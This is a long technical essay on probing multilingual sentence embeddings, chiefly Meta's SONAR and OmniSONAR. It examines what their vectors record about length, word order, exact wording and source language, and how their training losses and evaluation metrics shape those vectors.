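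*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks, which is that a representation can't contain anything about random labels. A prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on the control, although the paper's other tests had suggested that the probe learned very little by itself. Sentence vectors raise a further problem because sentences rarely recur. A probe that memorised a random label for each training sentence would gain nothing on the test set, so its control score would be reassuringly low whatever its capacity. The random labels therefore have to be assigned to something that recurs, such as particular words.

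A simpler check is to compare the probe with a classifier that only counts words. In *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* (2025), the best probe on a multilingual encoder classified Arabic questions with 85.7% accuracy, while a linear classifier using word frequencies reached 90.9%. For English, the probe was more accurate, at 97.3% compared with 83.6%. The Arabic result gives no reason to think that the encoder's vectors encode anything beyond which words were present.

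Even when a probe does read a property from a vector, the model may not use that property. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For some encoders, they kept only training pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes then read tense from one such encoder with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for the same design trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the word vectors the encoders started with. When the same design started with random word vectors and trained on the ordinary data, accuracy fell to 61.4%, still above the 50% expected by chance.

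To test use directly, researchers can remove a property and see what happens to the output. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They trained a linear probe for the property and deleted the direction it relied on. For a single direction w, the deletion is

$$x' = x-\frac{w\cdot x}{\|w\|^2}\,w.$$

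They then trained a new probe on what was left and repeated the process until no linear probe could do better than guessing the most common label. In the invented two-language example, one deletion would be enough, and the other 1,023 coordinates would stay unchanged.

A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, but removing this information did not make BERT's word predictions worse (94.0% were correct before and 94.2% after). A probe identified basic parts of speech with 92% accuracy, and removing that information cut correct predictions from 94.1% to 61.9%. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had essentially no correlation with how much removing the property hurt predictions. These figures are for words that were visible in BERT's input. When the word to be predicted was hidden, removing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy by about 0.8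 points.

Deletion has its own confounds. Removing part-of-speech information meant deleting 264 directions, and losing that many could hurt any model, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted 264 random directions. That reduced accuracy only to 89.7%. Deleting one property may also remove others correlated with it. To check for this, they gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its last step. Accuracy recovered fully for parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations between words, so deleting those relations had removed more than intended. The method also guarantees the removal of only linearly readable information, and a network with hidden layers might still recover what remains.

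Other interventions separate different parts of a vector. Adi and colleagues had suggested that averaged word vectors encode sentence length largely in their norm (the length of the vector), because averaging more words tends to give a shorter vector. In *Probing with Noise*, Klubička and Kelleher (2022) tested similar averages of GloVe word vectors by replacing each sentence vector with random numbers but keeping its norm. The probe's score fell from 0.948 to 0.548, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The norm therefore carries some information about sentence length, but far less than the rest of the vector. *LANGSAE EDITING* (2026) removes features associated with language from multilingual text vectors before measuring the distances between them in a search.

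Finding out what an LCM uses would require two such deletions, because the decoder and the predictor may use different properties. Deleting a property from a SONAR vector before decoding tests whether the decoder uses it. To test the predictor, the same property has to be deleted from the context vectors before prediction.

### Decoding as a probe

A decoder can serve as a probe whose output is text, so no one has to choose a property to test in advance. Kerscher and Eger (2020), in *Vec2Sent*, trained a decoder for each of nine sentence encoders on 1.4 million news sentences. One test sentence quoted someone called Stoller as saying "I'm not sure". The decoder for LASER, an older multilingual encoder also trained on translation, got everything right except the punctuation and the name, which became "inger". The decoders for two other encoders changed the name to "Bernstein" and "Spector".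 The decoder for averaged word vectors kept the name but wrote "I'm sure", which reverses the meaning.

"Bernstein" is a perfectly plausible surname, and nothing in the output marks it as less reliable than the words around it. This comes from how a decoder works. It picks each word yₜ using both the vector x and the words it has already written:

$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_t p(y_t\mid y_{<t},\,x)$$

If a vector records that the bridge closed on a weekday but not which one, the decoder may still write "The bridge closed on Monday."

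Adi and colleagues found signs of this in their autoencoders. As they increased the vector size from 750 to 1,000 dimensions, reconstruction improved, but a probe became worse at telling which words the sentence contained. They suspect that the larger decoder could fill in more by itself, so the vector needed to specify less. A bad reconstruction also doesn't prove that information is missing from the vector. On sentences with shuffled words, the reconstruction score of the 1,000-dimension autoencoder fell from 32.5 to 8.2 BLEU, while the probes did about as well as before. The vectors still held the words and their order, but the decoder was poor at writing text that didn't look like English.

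SONAR's decoder can write fluent text even from a vector that didn't come from encoding a sentence. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, Kersting, Castelli and colleagues (2026) averaged the SONAR vectors of a mild sentence and a more intense version of it, and the decoder turned the result into a coherent sentence of intermediate intensity. Fluent output is therefore not evidence that a vector, such as one predicted by an LCM, matches any real sentence.

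When the original sentence is available, changing one detail can separate the vector's contribution from the decoder's. One could encode "The bridge closed on Monday" and then the same sentence with each of the other weekdays. If the decoder returns the right day every time, the vectors must distinguish the days, because the decoder has no other source for them. Without an original sentence, the check has to be indirect. A 2026 Anthropic article in the Transformer Circuits Thread describes a method for turning a language model's internal vectors into written explanations. To test an explanation, the researchers edit it, convert both versions back into vectors, add the difference to the model's internal state, and check whether its behaviour changes as the edit implies. They also look for outside evidence. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the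 explanations suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in other languages.

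## How SONAR's training decides what the vector keeps

Duquenne and colleagues built SONAR from NLLB 1B, an earlier Meta model that translates between 200 languages with a 24-layer encoder and a 24-layer decoder. NLLB's encoder produces a vector for every token, and its decoder can use all of them to generate each word. SONAR's decoder receives only the average of the token vectors, so it may get details wrong if they were lost in the averaging.

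SONAR averages the token vectors only after the last layer, when each one also depends on the token's position and the surrounding words. The average can therefore preserve information about word order, which is lost when fixed word vectors are averaged. The team considered two other ways to get a single vector. Taking the largest value of each coordinate gave worse results, because the numbers fell outside the range NLLB had learned to work with. Using the vector of the end-of-sentence token made training unstable.

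### The three parts of the loss

Training continued on NLLB's translation data, with a loss that has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{translation}}+0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{distance}}+0.01\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{denoising}}$$

The translation loss is high when the decoder, given the vector of a sentence x, assigns a low probability to the words of its translation y. Leaving out the day the bridge closed therefore raises the loss. In principle, recording whether the English said "closed" or "shut" doesn't lower the loss if both have the same French translation. But human translators tend to follow the structure of the original, and a passive often stays passive, so recording some of the wording probably does help.

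The translation loss doesn't require a sentence and its translation to have similar vectors. Duquenne and colleagues point out that a deep decoder can learn to produce the same output from two distant points. LASER, an older encoder, used a shallow decoder to make this harder. SONAR keeps its deep decoder and adds the distance loss, ‖E(x) − E(y)‖², where E(x) is the encoder's vector for x. This penalises every difference between the two vectors, whether it comes from the language, the word order or the level of politeness. On its own, the distance loss could be minimised by giving every sentence the same vector. The translation loss prevents this, because the decoder would be unable to tell sentences apart.

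The denoising loss trains the model to reconstruct a sentence, in the same language, from a damaged copy, typically one with some words hidden or deleted. This trains the encoder to record exact wording. Plain auto-encoding also trains the model to reproduce the sentence, but from an undamaged copy, which is much easier.

The distance and denoising losses conflict. Suppose "The bridge closed" has vector a, "The bridge shut" has vector b, and both are paired with a French sentence that has vector f. The distance loss is ‖a − f‖² + ‖b − f‖², which is smallest when a, b and f are all equal. But if a equals b, the vector doesn't indicate which English verb the decoder should restore, and the denoising loss penalizes restoring the wrong one. The weights of 0.1 and 0.01 therefore help determine how much of the difference between "closed" and "shut" the vectors keep.

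### How BLEU, xsim and xsim++ work

BLEU scores a text by the word sequences it shares with a reference. Let pₙ be the share of the text's n-word sequences that also appear in the reference, c the length of the text and r the length of the reference. Then

$$\text{BLEU}=100\cdot\min\!\big(1,\,e^{1-r/c}\big)\cdot(p_1p_2p_3p_4)^{1/4}.$$

The middle factor lowers the score of texts that are too short. SONAR's evaluations use spBLEU, which counts subword pieces instead of words, so it also works for languages written without spaces.

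BLEU measures wording, so it can rank a false sentence above a true one. For example, if the reference is "The bridge closed on Monday after inspectors found a crack," replacing "closed" with "shut" leaves 9/10 of the single words, 7/9 of the two-word sequences, 5/8 of the three-word sequences and 4/7 of the four-word sequences matching, for a BLEU of 71. Replacing "a crack" with "no crack" gives 9/10, 7/9, 6/8 and 5/7, for a BLEU of 78. The second change alters the meaning more but scores higher because it is near the end of the sentence, where fewer sequences contain the changed word.

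The xsim test involves no decoder. It takes N sentences xᵢ in one language and their English translations yᵢ, and looks for the English sentence whose vector is most similar to that of xᵢ. The score is the share of failures:

$$\text{xsim}=\frac{1}{N}\,\Big|\big\{\,i:\ \arg\max_j\ \text{sim}\big(E(x_i),E(y_j)\big)\neq i\,\big\}\Big|$$

Duquenne and colleagues use cosine similarity for sim. Many encoders reach 0% error on this test for many languages, because the roughly 1,000 test sentences differ so much in topic that the topic alone is nearly enough to identify the right translation. *xSIM++* (Chen, Heffernan and colleagues, 2023) makes the test harder by adding English decoys, which are near-copies with a changed name, number or negation, but otherwise computes the error rate in the same way.

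Both tests were designed for mining, searching web text for pairs of sentences that can train translation systems. Chen and colleagues trained such systems on mined data and checked whether the tests predicted which of two encoders had found the better data. The xsim++ score was right for 72% of encoder pairs and xsim for 35%. Barrault and colleagues later cited SONAR's results on these two tests when explaining why they chose it as a "highly semantic" space for the LCM.

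A low error rate is good evidence that a vector records names, numbers and negation. It is weaker evidence that the vector doesn't record the sentence's language, because all the candidates are in English. Suppose one coordinate were always +3 for English and −3 for French, all vectors had the same length, and translations matched on every other coordinate. The language coordinate would lower a French sentence's similarity to every English candidate equally, so the right translation would still win. Both error rates could be zero even though that coordinate alone would be enough to identify the language.

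### What the SONAR experiments found

Duquenne and colleagues trained versions of the model with different losses and tested them on FLORES-200, a set of sentences with human translations in 200 languages. The first three columns of results are spBLEU scores, where higher is better, and the last two are error rates in percent. All are averages over the 200 languages, and reconstruction in English is much better than average.

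| Training | Translation into English | Translation from English | Auto-encoding | xsim | xsim++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation only | 33.2 | 21.1 | 28.6 | 1.3 | 19.6 |
| Translation + plain auto-encoding | 17.6 | 18.6 | 94.6 | 15.9 | 65.7 |
| Translation + 0.1 denoising | 31.6 | 20.9 | 41.6 | 2.6 | 26.2 |
| Translation + 0.1 distance | 31.7 | 20.2 | 27.2 | 1.3 | 14.3 |
| All three (SONAR) | 32.9 | 20.7 | 32.4 | 1.4 | 15.2 |
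| SONAR, decoder trained further | 32.7 | 21.6 | 41.7 | 1.4 | 15.2 |
| NLLB 1B, no single vector | 35.2 | 24.9 | 39.0 | 3.7 | 49.6 |

Compressing each sentence into one vector lowers translation scores by only 2.0 points into English and 3.8 points from English, but training through that vector changes the vectors considerably. Averaging NLLB's token vectors without further training gave an xsim error of only 3.7% but an xsim++ error of 49.6%. The averages were good enough to identify the topic but often failed on the details. They may have lost details such as numbers because NLLB's decoder could read a number from its own token vector, so the average never had to preserve it. Training through the single vector reduced the xsim++ error to 19.6%.

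The size of the vector doesn't limit SONAR's reconstructions, since the version with plain auto-encoding could restore almost the exact wording. A rough calculation also suggests that the vector has plenty of room. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025), which studies the input vectors of ordinary language models, points out that 2,048 numbers of 16 bits each contain 32,768 bits, enough in theory to specify about 1,931 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,256. By the same arithmetic, SONAR's 1,024 numbers could specify about 965 tokens, many times the length of a typical sentence. In the paper's experiments, a language model could reproduce up to 1,568 tokens almost perfectly from a single vector.

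Storing text this way doesn't make its meaning usable, though. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) argues that if such vectors encoded meaning, a model should still be able to do other tasks with them, but reports that the model loses capabilities.

Something similar happened to the SONAR version with plain auto-encoding, which failed most of the xsim++ searches and lost almost half its score in translation into English. Duquenne and colleagues conclude that the model had stopped learning language-agnostic vectors, because copying is easier to learn than translating. A vector that is ideal for restoring a French sentence may be far from the vector of its English translation.

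The next two rows of the table show a milder form of the same conflict. Denoising with a weight of 0.1 raised the auto-encoding score by 13 points and the xsim++ error by 6.6. The distance loss cut the xsim++ error by 5.3 points and slightly lowered all three decoding scores. For the published model, the team kept the distance loss and reduced the denoising weight to 0.01. Compared with the version without denoising, this raised the auto-encoding score by 5.2 points and the xsim++ error by 0.9, which the team considered acceptable. Larger denoising weights made the error worse. SONAR's vectors therefore reflect a compromise that Meta chose for translation and search, years before anyone proposed using them to audit a model.

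The auto-encoding column doesn't directly measure what the vectors contain. The translation-only decoder was never trained to reproduce a sentence in its original language, so some of the gain from denoising may come from the decoder learning that task. BLEU also penalises paraphrases, which lowers the scores, as the team saw when they decoded vectors computed from speech. SONAR's transcripts of French recordings scored 64.1 BLEU, compared with 82.0 for OpenAI's Whisper v2. The two were closer on BERTScore, at 0.939 and 0.969, because it compares texts using a language model's vectors and is more tolerant of paraphrase.

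### Training the decoder between translations

The second SONAR row, where the score rises from 32.4 to 41.7, shows most clearly that reconstruction scores depend on the decoder. Duquenne and colleagues froze the encoder and trained only the decoder for another 50,000 updates, so the vectors did not change. At least the wording behind this 9.3-point gain was therefore already recoverable from the vectors, except for any part that came from the improved decoder's better guesses.

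They call the method random interpolation decoding. For a sentence x and its translation y, they pick a random point on the line between the two vectors,

$$z=\lambda E(x)+(1-\lambda)E(y),\qquad 0\le\lambda\le1,$$

and train the decoder to write y from z. With λ = 1, this is ordinary translation. With λ = 0, it is auto-encoding. The values in between mix the two tasks.

The correct output is the same everywhere on the line, so the decoder should learn to ignore the direction E(x) − E(y). If the vectors of translations differ mainly because of their languages, the decoder should learn to ignore language differences in the vector and take the output language from the separate label it receives. This is an inference from the training method, and the SONAR paper doesn't test it directly. If it is right, a vector could carry a clear trace of its source language that doesn't affect the decoded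 text.

The same training should also teach the decoder to fill in details. French has a formal and an informal word for "you", and English doesn't. When x is English and y is a French sentence with the formal "vous", the decoder has to write "vous" even from the English end of the line, where the vector may not encode formality, so it can only learn to guess from the rest of the sentence.

### What OmniSONAR changed

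A weakness of the distance loss is that the encoder can reduce it by making its vectors shorter. If all vectors become ten times shorter, the squared distances become a hundred times smaller, and the decoder can compensate by multiplying its input by ten. SONAR's vectors are shorter than OmniSONAR's. On a set of video captions, Qiu and colleagues measured average lengths of 0.264 for SONAR and 1.69 for OmniSONAR, and total variances of 0.049 and 1.83. They take this as support for earlier reports that SONAR's space has "collapsed".

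These numbers are weaker evidence of damage than the word suggests. Dividing the variance by the squared length gives about 0.70 for SONAR and 0.64 for OmniSONAR, so relative to their size, SONAR's vectors are spread out at least as widely as OmniSONAR's. Janeiro and colleagues also found that SONAR's variation extends over many dimensions, unlike that of most other encoders they compared. Storing small values at low precision can cause problems, but an LCM rescales the coordinates before using them.

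For OmniSONAR, Janeiro and colleagues replaced the distance loss with a contrastive loss, which rewards a sentence for being closer to its translation than to other sentences. With φ(x, y) = 100 · cos(E(x), E(y)) and a margin m of 0.3, the loss for sentence i is

$$-\log\frac{e^{\varphi(x_i,y_i)-m}}{e^{\varphi(x_i,y_i)-m}+\sum_{n}e^{\varphi(x_i,y_n)}},$$

where the sum runs over unrelated sentences in the same training batch. Shrinking the vectors no longer helps, since cosine similarity ignores length. The translation loss stays, and the denoising loss is gone. In a further stage, the team added hard negatives, which are near-copies with altered meaning that Llama 3.3 70B wrote for the purpose. They also started from Llama 3.2 1B instead of NLLB, and took the vector of a special token at the start of the sentence instead of an average.

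The team measured the contribution of each loss in short runs of 5,000 steps, on an older version of the training data.

| Training | xsim (%) | xsim++ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive loss only | 0.71 | 16.23 |
| Contrastive + decoder (translation) loss | 0.65 | 8.95 |
| Contrastive + decoder loss + hard negatives | 0.76 | 7.06 |
| Distance + decoder loss | 0.92 | 12.54 |

The decoder loss makes the largest difference. Without it, the encoder only has to tell a translation from unrelated sentences, and the topic is usually enough for that. With it, the vector has to specify the day so that the decoder can write "Monday". Replacing the distance loss with a contrastive loss also helps, by 3.6 points. The finished model has an xsim++ error of 6.1%, compared with 15.3% for SONAR in the same test, although it also benefits from more data and a different starting model. Meta's LCM doesn't get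 these gains. Its predictor was trained on the original SONAR vectors, so Qiu and colleagues still had to run it on those.

The hard negatives may have had a side effect. In one test, a Portuguese sentence says that 15 cm of rain could breach the levees. OmniSONAR matched it to a decoy that says 15 inches instead of the correct English translation, which says 6 inches. Janeiro and colleagues suspect that the hard negatives trained the encoder to rely on matching numerals, which are usually a good sign of matching meaning but were misleading here because the units differed.

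OmniSONAR also complicates the trade-off between wording and alignment. The team trained a new decoder, built on Llama 3.2 3B, to rebuild whole English documents from their sequences of sentence vectors. On 100 documents averaging 6,725 characters, it scored 99.71 BLEU. The test covered only English, and the decoder could use neighbouring sentences as context, but guessing from context could not reproduce a long text almost word for word. The vectors therefore keep nearly all of the English wording while aligning translations far better than SONAR's do, even though none of the losses used to train the space required exact reconstruction. Differences in wording may change the vectors too little to interfere with finding translations. If so, better alignment across languages doesn't mean that an encoder has discarded the wording.

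## How far the vector records length, word order and exact wording

Two sentences can express the same proposition but differ in length, word order and wording. SONAR's training losses reward both keeping and discarding such differences, so only measurements can show how much the vectors keep. Scores on tens of thousands of English sentences measure how well the vectors keep exact wording, but there is much less evidence on length and word order.

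### Length

One coordinate of the SONAR vector falls almost linearly as sentences get longer. In an appendix, *SPARTA* correlates each coordinate with the number of tokens in 790 queries from ReasonSeg, a benchmark for finding objects in images. Coordinate 654 had a correlation of −0.956, so it accounts for 91% of the variance in length. The correlations for 100 randomly chosen coordinates averaged 0.20 in absolute value.

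Coordinate 654's correlation with length is too strong to be explained by picking the best of 1,024 coordinates. If none of them were related to length, the highest correlation over 790 queries would be only about 0.12. The random coordinates are still a poor comparison, because the best of any group beats the average. The second-best coordinate would be a better comparison, but the appendix doesn't report it.

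The team conclude that SONAR stores length in a "disentangled coordinate". That would require coordinate 654 to carry length and little else, and the other coordinates to carry little about length. A correlation with length can't establish either point, and the random coordinates are evidence against the second. Their correlations with length average about 0.20 in size, compared with the 0.03 or so expected if they had no link to length. Length seems to affect much of the vector and to be especially easy to read from coordinate 654.

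It is harder to tell whether coordinate 654 encodes anything besides length, because longer sentences usually say more. Li, Wu and Cui (2026), in *Verifiable but Not Predictable*, measured this relationship on Wikipedia sentences that human annotators had divided into propositions. In their test set, the number of tokens and the number of propositions had a rank correlation of 0.81 (1 would mean that both put the sentences in exactly the same order). If the same correlation held for the ReasonSeg queries, a coordinate with a correlation of 0.956 with length would also have to correlate with the number of propositions, at somewhere between 0.60 and 0.95. Someone who had looked only at propositions could then have concluded that coordinate 654 encodes their number.

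Li and colleagues also show how to separate length from amount of content. They trained linear probes to predict the number of propositions in a sentence from the vectors of three encoders, MiniLM and two sizes of Qwen3-Embedding. Token count alone predicted this number better than two of the three probes did. But after the team removed the variation that length could explain from both the predictions and the true counts, the correlation between them was 0.40 to 0.49 for the probes and about zero for the token count. They also compared 2,341 pairs of sentences with equal token counts but different numbers of propositions. The probes picked the sentence with more propositions 67% to 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These vectors therefore carry some information about the amount of content beyond length. Li and colleagues didn't test SONAR, and nobody else seems to have run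 the same check on it.

The SPARTA analysis has other gaps. It covers one set of short English queries, so the straight line may not hold for sentences of 200 characters. The appendix gives SONAR's vector size as 768 instead of 1,024, possibly a slip, since some versions of CLIP, the encoder it compares with SONAR, have 768 dimensions. The team also normalised the vectors "to remove scale effects" without giving the formula. If they divided each vector by its norm, and the norm changes with sentence length, then even a coordinate with the same raw value for every sentence would track length after normalisation. Repeating the analysis on raw vectors would rule this out. The team also didn't test how changing coordinate 654 affects the decoded text, so it isn't known whether the coordinate affects when the decoder stops.

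They point out that two paraphrases of different lengths may look less similar than they should. In the appendix, each query comes with up to five paraphrases, and the team checked how many of each sentence's nearest neighbours were its own paraphrases. SONAR kept paraphrases together about as well as CLIP, but less well as sentences got longer. Differences in length could be one cause, but longer sentences can also be rephrased in more ways, and the appendix doesn't separate these explanations.

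### Word order and position

Word order is partly a surface property, but it also affects meaning, since "Ana warned Ben" and "Ben warned Ana" use the same words to describe different events. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026), which uses standard probing tasks on language models, classes sentence length and word content as surface properties but the detection of two swapped words as a higher-order one. An encoder that ignored word order would fail at translation. The question here is whether SONAR records more about word order than the proposition requires.

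Some informal experiments on SONAR began with strings that express no proposition. The experimenter encoded the token "dog" among filler tokens, as in `_ dog _ _ _`, and moved it one place at a time through about 20 positions. The vectors formed an arc when plotted in the two directions along which they varied most, with smaller steps towards the end. The decoder returned the right string each time, but in strings of more than about 30 tokens it began to misplace or lose the word. The vector must therefore record position even when position doesn't affect meaning. The arc is less informative than it looks, because vectors that change gradually along any sequence often form an arc in this kind of plot.

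Subtracting the vector for `_ dog _ _ _ _` from the vector for `_ _ dog _ _ _` gives a difference that corresponds to moving a word one place to the right. When this difference was added to the vector for `_ cat _ _ _ _`, the decoder wrote `_ _ cat _ _ _`. This worked only when the filler token was the same. With another filler, the vectors again followed an arc as the word moved, but it was a different arc, so the experiments found no general direction for moving a word.

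Differences between vectors can also replace words:

| Difference added | Text encoded | Text decoded |
|---|---|---|
| `_ _ _ cat _` minus `_ _ _ dog _` | dog a bit dog b | cat a bit cat b |
| `dog _ _ cat _` minus `dog _ _ dog _` | dog is happy dog now | dog is happy cat now |
| `_ _ apple _ _` minus `_ _ bit _ _` | dog a bit dog b | dog a likes dog b |

The first difference changed both occurrences of "dog", although the experimenter computed it with "cat" and "dog" in the fourth position. It seems to encode the word's identity but little about its position. The second difference, computed from strings in which one "dog" stays and the other changes, altered only the fourth word. So a SONAR vector can specify which word goes where, but position isn't a separate component that can be combined freely with any word.

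In the third case, the edit should have replaced the verb "bit" with "apple", but the decoder wrote a different verb. The experimenter's explanation is that the decoder tends to produce valid text and won't put a noun where a verb should be. The fault may instead lie in the vector, because a difference computed among fillers may not mean "apple instead of bit" in a sentence. One example isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

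Kersting and colleagues got similar word-by-word changes from ordinary sentences. They moved in a straight line from the vector of "I like to run in the park" to that of "I like to walk in the library". A quarter of the way along, the decoder still produced the first sentence. Halfway, it produced "I like to walk in the park", and at three quarters it produced the second sentence. Another pair described a restaurant, first with terrible food and slow service, then with excellent food and prompt service. The midpoint decoded to excellent food and slow service, a combination found in neither original, so the parts of a sentence can change separately. The changes came in jumps, though, which suggests that the decoder was producing the nearest sensible sentence each time.

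Another informal experiment gives broader evidence. It trained a linear probe to tell grammatical sentences from jumbled versions of them using their SONAR vectors, and the probe was right for 93% of test sentences. Both versions contain the same words, so the probe must have relied on order. The weights it learned on English also worked for other languages. The test is easy, because jumbling breaks almost every phrase, whereas the swapped-word task in Conneau and colleagues' set changes only one pair of neighbouring words. The probe also had to recognise only whether the order was normal, and didn't have to tell one normal order from another, such as "On Monday the bridge closed" from "The bridge closed on Monday".

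These informal experiments took a matter of days and used hand-picked strings or small sets of sentences. The person who ran the position and word-swap tests urged caution about the conclusions, which might be rationalisations of the results. The successful edits still show that SONAR can record the position of a word that has no grammatical role, but they don't show how much it records about word order in ordinary prose.

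### Exact wording

SONAR's average reconstruction score over 200 languages is low, but its scores for English are higher. Barrault and colleagues encoded and decoded English sentences from four collections, using all of the FLORES development set and 10,000 sentences from each of the others. They used BLEU to compare the standard decoder with one they had trained further on English sentences with noise added to their vectors.

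| Decoder | FLORES | News (CNN/Daily Mail) | Books (Gutenberg) | Web text (C4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.5 | 75.9 | 70.5 | 75.7 |
| Trained further on English | 88.0 | 87.6 | 85.6 | 87.5 |

These scores correspond to fairly few errors. If sentences were 20 words long and all errors were isolated one-word substitutions, a score of 79.5 would imply about 1.4 changed words per sentence, and 88.0 about 0.85. *SPARTA* reports a BLEU score of 72 on the same scale for SONAR on the ReasonSeg queries. In the informal experiments, about 300 fairly short English sentences written by a language model all seemed to come back word for word.

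The decoder couldn't recover wording this closely unless SONAR gave different vectors to many sentences with the same meaning. But Duquenne and colleagues warn that the decoder may have supplied some of the words itself.

Paraphrase errors also don't set an upper limit on how much wording a vector contains, because the decoder may fail to recover wording that is there. In the SONAR paper's sentence about Dr. Ehud Ur, the decoder changed only three of 36 words ("cautioned", "days" and "chair", which became "chairman"), and the vector may still have held the original words. The second decoder in the table restored far more of the wording from the same kind of vectors (15 points more on books), although some of that gain may come from better guessing.

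Some of these rewordings also change the meaning. The decoder replaced "chair" with "chairman", which usually implies that the professor is a man, and the original sentence didn't specify the professor's gender.

SONAR's vectors keep more of a sentence's form than a decoder needs to write an acceptable sentence, and one reason is the denoising loss. A defender of the concept view could reply that a decoder needs some form to write any sentence, and this does explain much of what the vector holds, such as names and numbers. But the decoder doesn't need the exact wording, since it could write "closed" every time and never "shut" without changing the proposition.

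The predictor in an LCM has a harder task because sentence vectors reflect wording as well as content. In training, a prediction that expresses the right proposition in different words still counts as partly wrong, which pushes the predictor to learn style along with content.

### Moving a vector towards simpler wording

If SONAR vectors record style in a regular way, it should be possible to change the style of a sentence by changing its vector. Shardlow (2025), in *Text Simplification with Sentence Embeddings*, tried this with reading difficulty, after first checking whether difficulty survives encoding and decoding. On 2,000 sentences from ASSET, a set of sentences with simplified versions, the originals had an average US school grade level of 11.25 before encoding and 11.18 after decoding. The simplified versions went from 8.46 to 8.55. The grade formula uses only words per sentence and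 syllables per word, so SONAR evidently keeps the approximate length of sentences and words, at least on average.

Shardlow then trained a small network (4.2 million parameters) on about 488,000 pairs of complex and simple sentences. The network takes the SONAR vector of the complex sentence and is trained to output a vector as close as possible to that of the simple one. The ordinary SONAR decoder then turns the output into text. These are its results on ASSET's test sentences, alongside those of an older simplification system and GPT-3.5. The meaning score comes from BLEURT, a model trained on human ratings, which compares each output with the reference simplifications.

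| Text | Grade level | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 11.7 | – |
| Human simplifications | 8.2 | – |
| Network on SONAR vectors | 8.3 | 0.59 |
| Older system (MUSS) | 7.1 | 0.72 |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.0 | 0.73 |

The network reached almost exactly the right reading level but lost more of the meaning than the other systems. One likely reason is that a complex sentence has many good simplifications and the network averages them, a problem that also affects Meta's regression LCM. The experiment shows that reading level changes predictably across SONAR's space, but not that one can change it without changing the proposition. Even the human simplifications don't fully preserve the proposition, since simplifying often means leaving details out.

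The network, trained only on English, had mixed success in other languages. Its meaning score was 0.47 on German web texts and 0.27 on Spanish announcements of clinical trials. Shardlow suggests that the German score may be higher because German is closer to English. The medical subject matter may also explain part of the low Spanish score, since the network scored only 0.47 on English medical sentences.

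### How to control for meaning

To find out whether a vector records length itself, one has to vary length and hold the proposition fixed. The ReasonSeg paraphrases would make this cheap. Let xᵢⱼ be the value of coordinate 654 for paraphrase j of query i, and tᵢⱼ its token count. Subtracting the average of each group of paraphrases gives

$$\tilde x_{ij}=x_{ij}-\bar x_i,\qquad \tilde t_{ij}=t_{ij}-\bar t_i.$$

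Subtracting one paraphrase's value from the other's removes whatever the two values share, including the part that depends on their common proposition. If the difference in value still has a strong negative correlation with the difference in length, the coordinate follows length, but if the correlation disappears, it was following content. The paraphrases would have to be exact, because a longer version that adds a detail also adds meaning.

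Sentences such as "On Monday the bridge closed" and "The bridge closed on Monday" are useful for testing word order because they express the same proposition in the same words. A researcher could train a probe to tell the two patterns apart and test it on sentences about other subjects. High accuracy would mean that the vector records more about word order than is needed to identify the proposition, although someone who counts emphasis as part of meaning might disagree.

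To test how far the vector records exact wording, one can encode "The bridge shut" and "The bridge closed", then compare the probability that the decoder gives to "shut" after "The bridge" with each vector.

$$\log\frac{p\big(\text{shut}\mid\text{The bridge},\,E(\text{The bridge shut})\big)}{p\big(\text{shut}\mid\text{The bridge},\,E(\text{The bridge closed})\big)}$$

The text so far is the same in both cases, so any difference must come from the vectors. If the value is reliably above zero over many such pairs, the vectors distinguish the two verbs, even if the decoder writes "closed" both times.

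Any probe on whole vectors would also need far more data than the informal experiments used. Li and colleagues describe a pilot study in which they used 48 sentences, far fewer than the number of coordinates in each vector. They had also rescaled the vectors using the same sentences they tested the probe on. The probe reproduced the labels of sentences it was supposed to predict, and the results looked plausible. In the pilot, the length-corrected correlation with the number of propositions was 0.14 for the older encoder and 0.58 for the newer one. With 5,062 training sentences and a separate test set, the older encoder scored 0.49, slightly above both newer ones, and the team retracted the pilot's figures.

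## Whether the vector reveals the language or medium of its source

Translation changes nearly all the words of a sentence and often their order, but it should leave the proposition alone. It is therefore a good test of whether SONAR's vectors leave wording behind. SONAR is short for "sentence-level multimodal and language-agnostic representations", but "language-agnostic" can mean at least three things:

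- A sentence's translation is its nearest neighbour.
- A classifier trained on vectors from one language works on vectors from others.
- Nobody can tell from a vector which language the sentence was in.

SONAR is very good at matching translations and fairly good at transfer, but its vectors seem to give the language away.

### How a language signal can coexist with good matching

*A Simple and Effective Method To Eliminate the Self Language Bias* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) takes a weak and a strong version of nearest-neighbour matching from earlier work. Under weak alignment, the English sentence closest to a French one is its translation. Strong alignment also requires the translation to be closer to the French sentence than any unrelated French sentence is.

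A simple model shows how these relate to recovering the language. Suppose the vector of sentence s in language l is m(s) + d_l, where m(s) depends only on the meaning and d_l is a fixed offset for the language. Let δ be the difference between the French and English offsets, and suppose it is at right angles to all differences in meaning. The squared distance from a French sentence s to another sentence t is then

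$$\|m(s)-m(t)\|^2+\|\delta\|^2\ \text{ if } t \text{ is English},\qquad \|m(s)-m(t)\|^2\ \text{ if } t \text{ is French}.$$

As in the earlier xsim example, the translation ranks first among English candidates however long δ is. When French candidates are included, it ranks first only if δ is shorter than the distance between s and the nearest unrelated French sentence. The language can be recovered unless δ is zero.

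Duquenne and colleagues measured an xsim error of 0.1% for SONAR on the 98 languages it shares with two older encoders. All the candidates in that test are English, so it checks only weak alignment. *Universal Sentence Representation Learning with Conditional Masked Language Model* (2020) defines "language agnostic" more strictly, as being neutral with respect to language information. But its test checks which languages a search returns, so it would miss a language signal too small to change the ranking.

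### English and Spanish in SONAR

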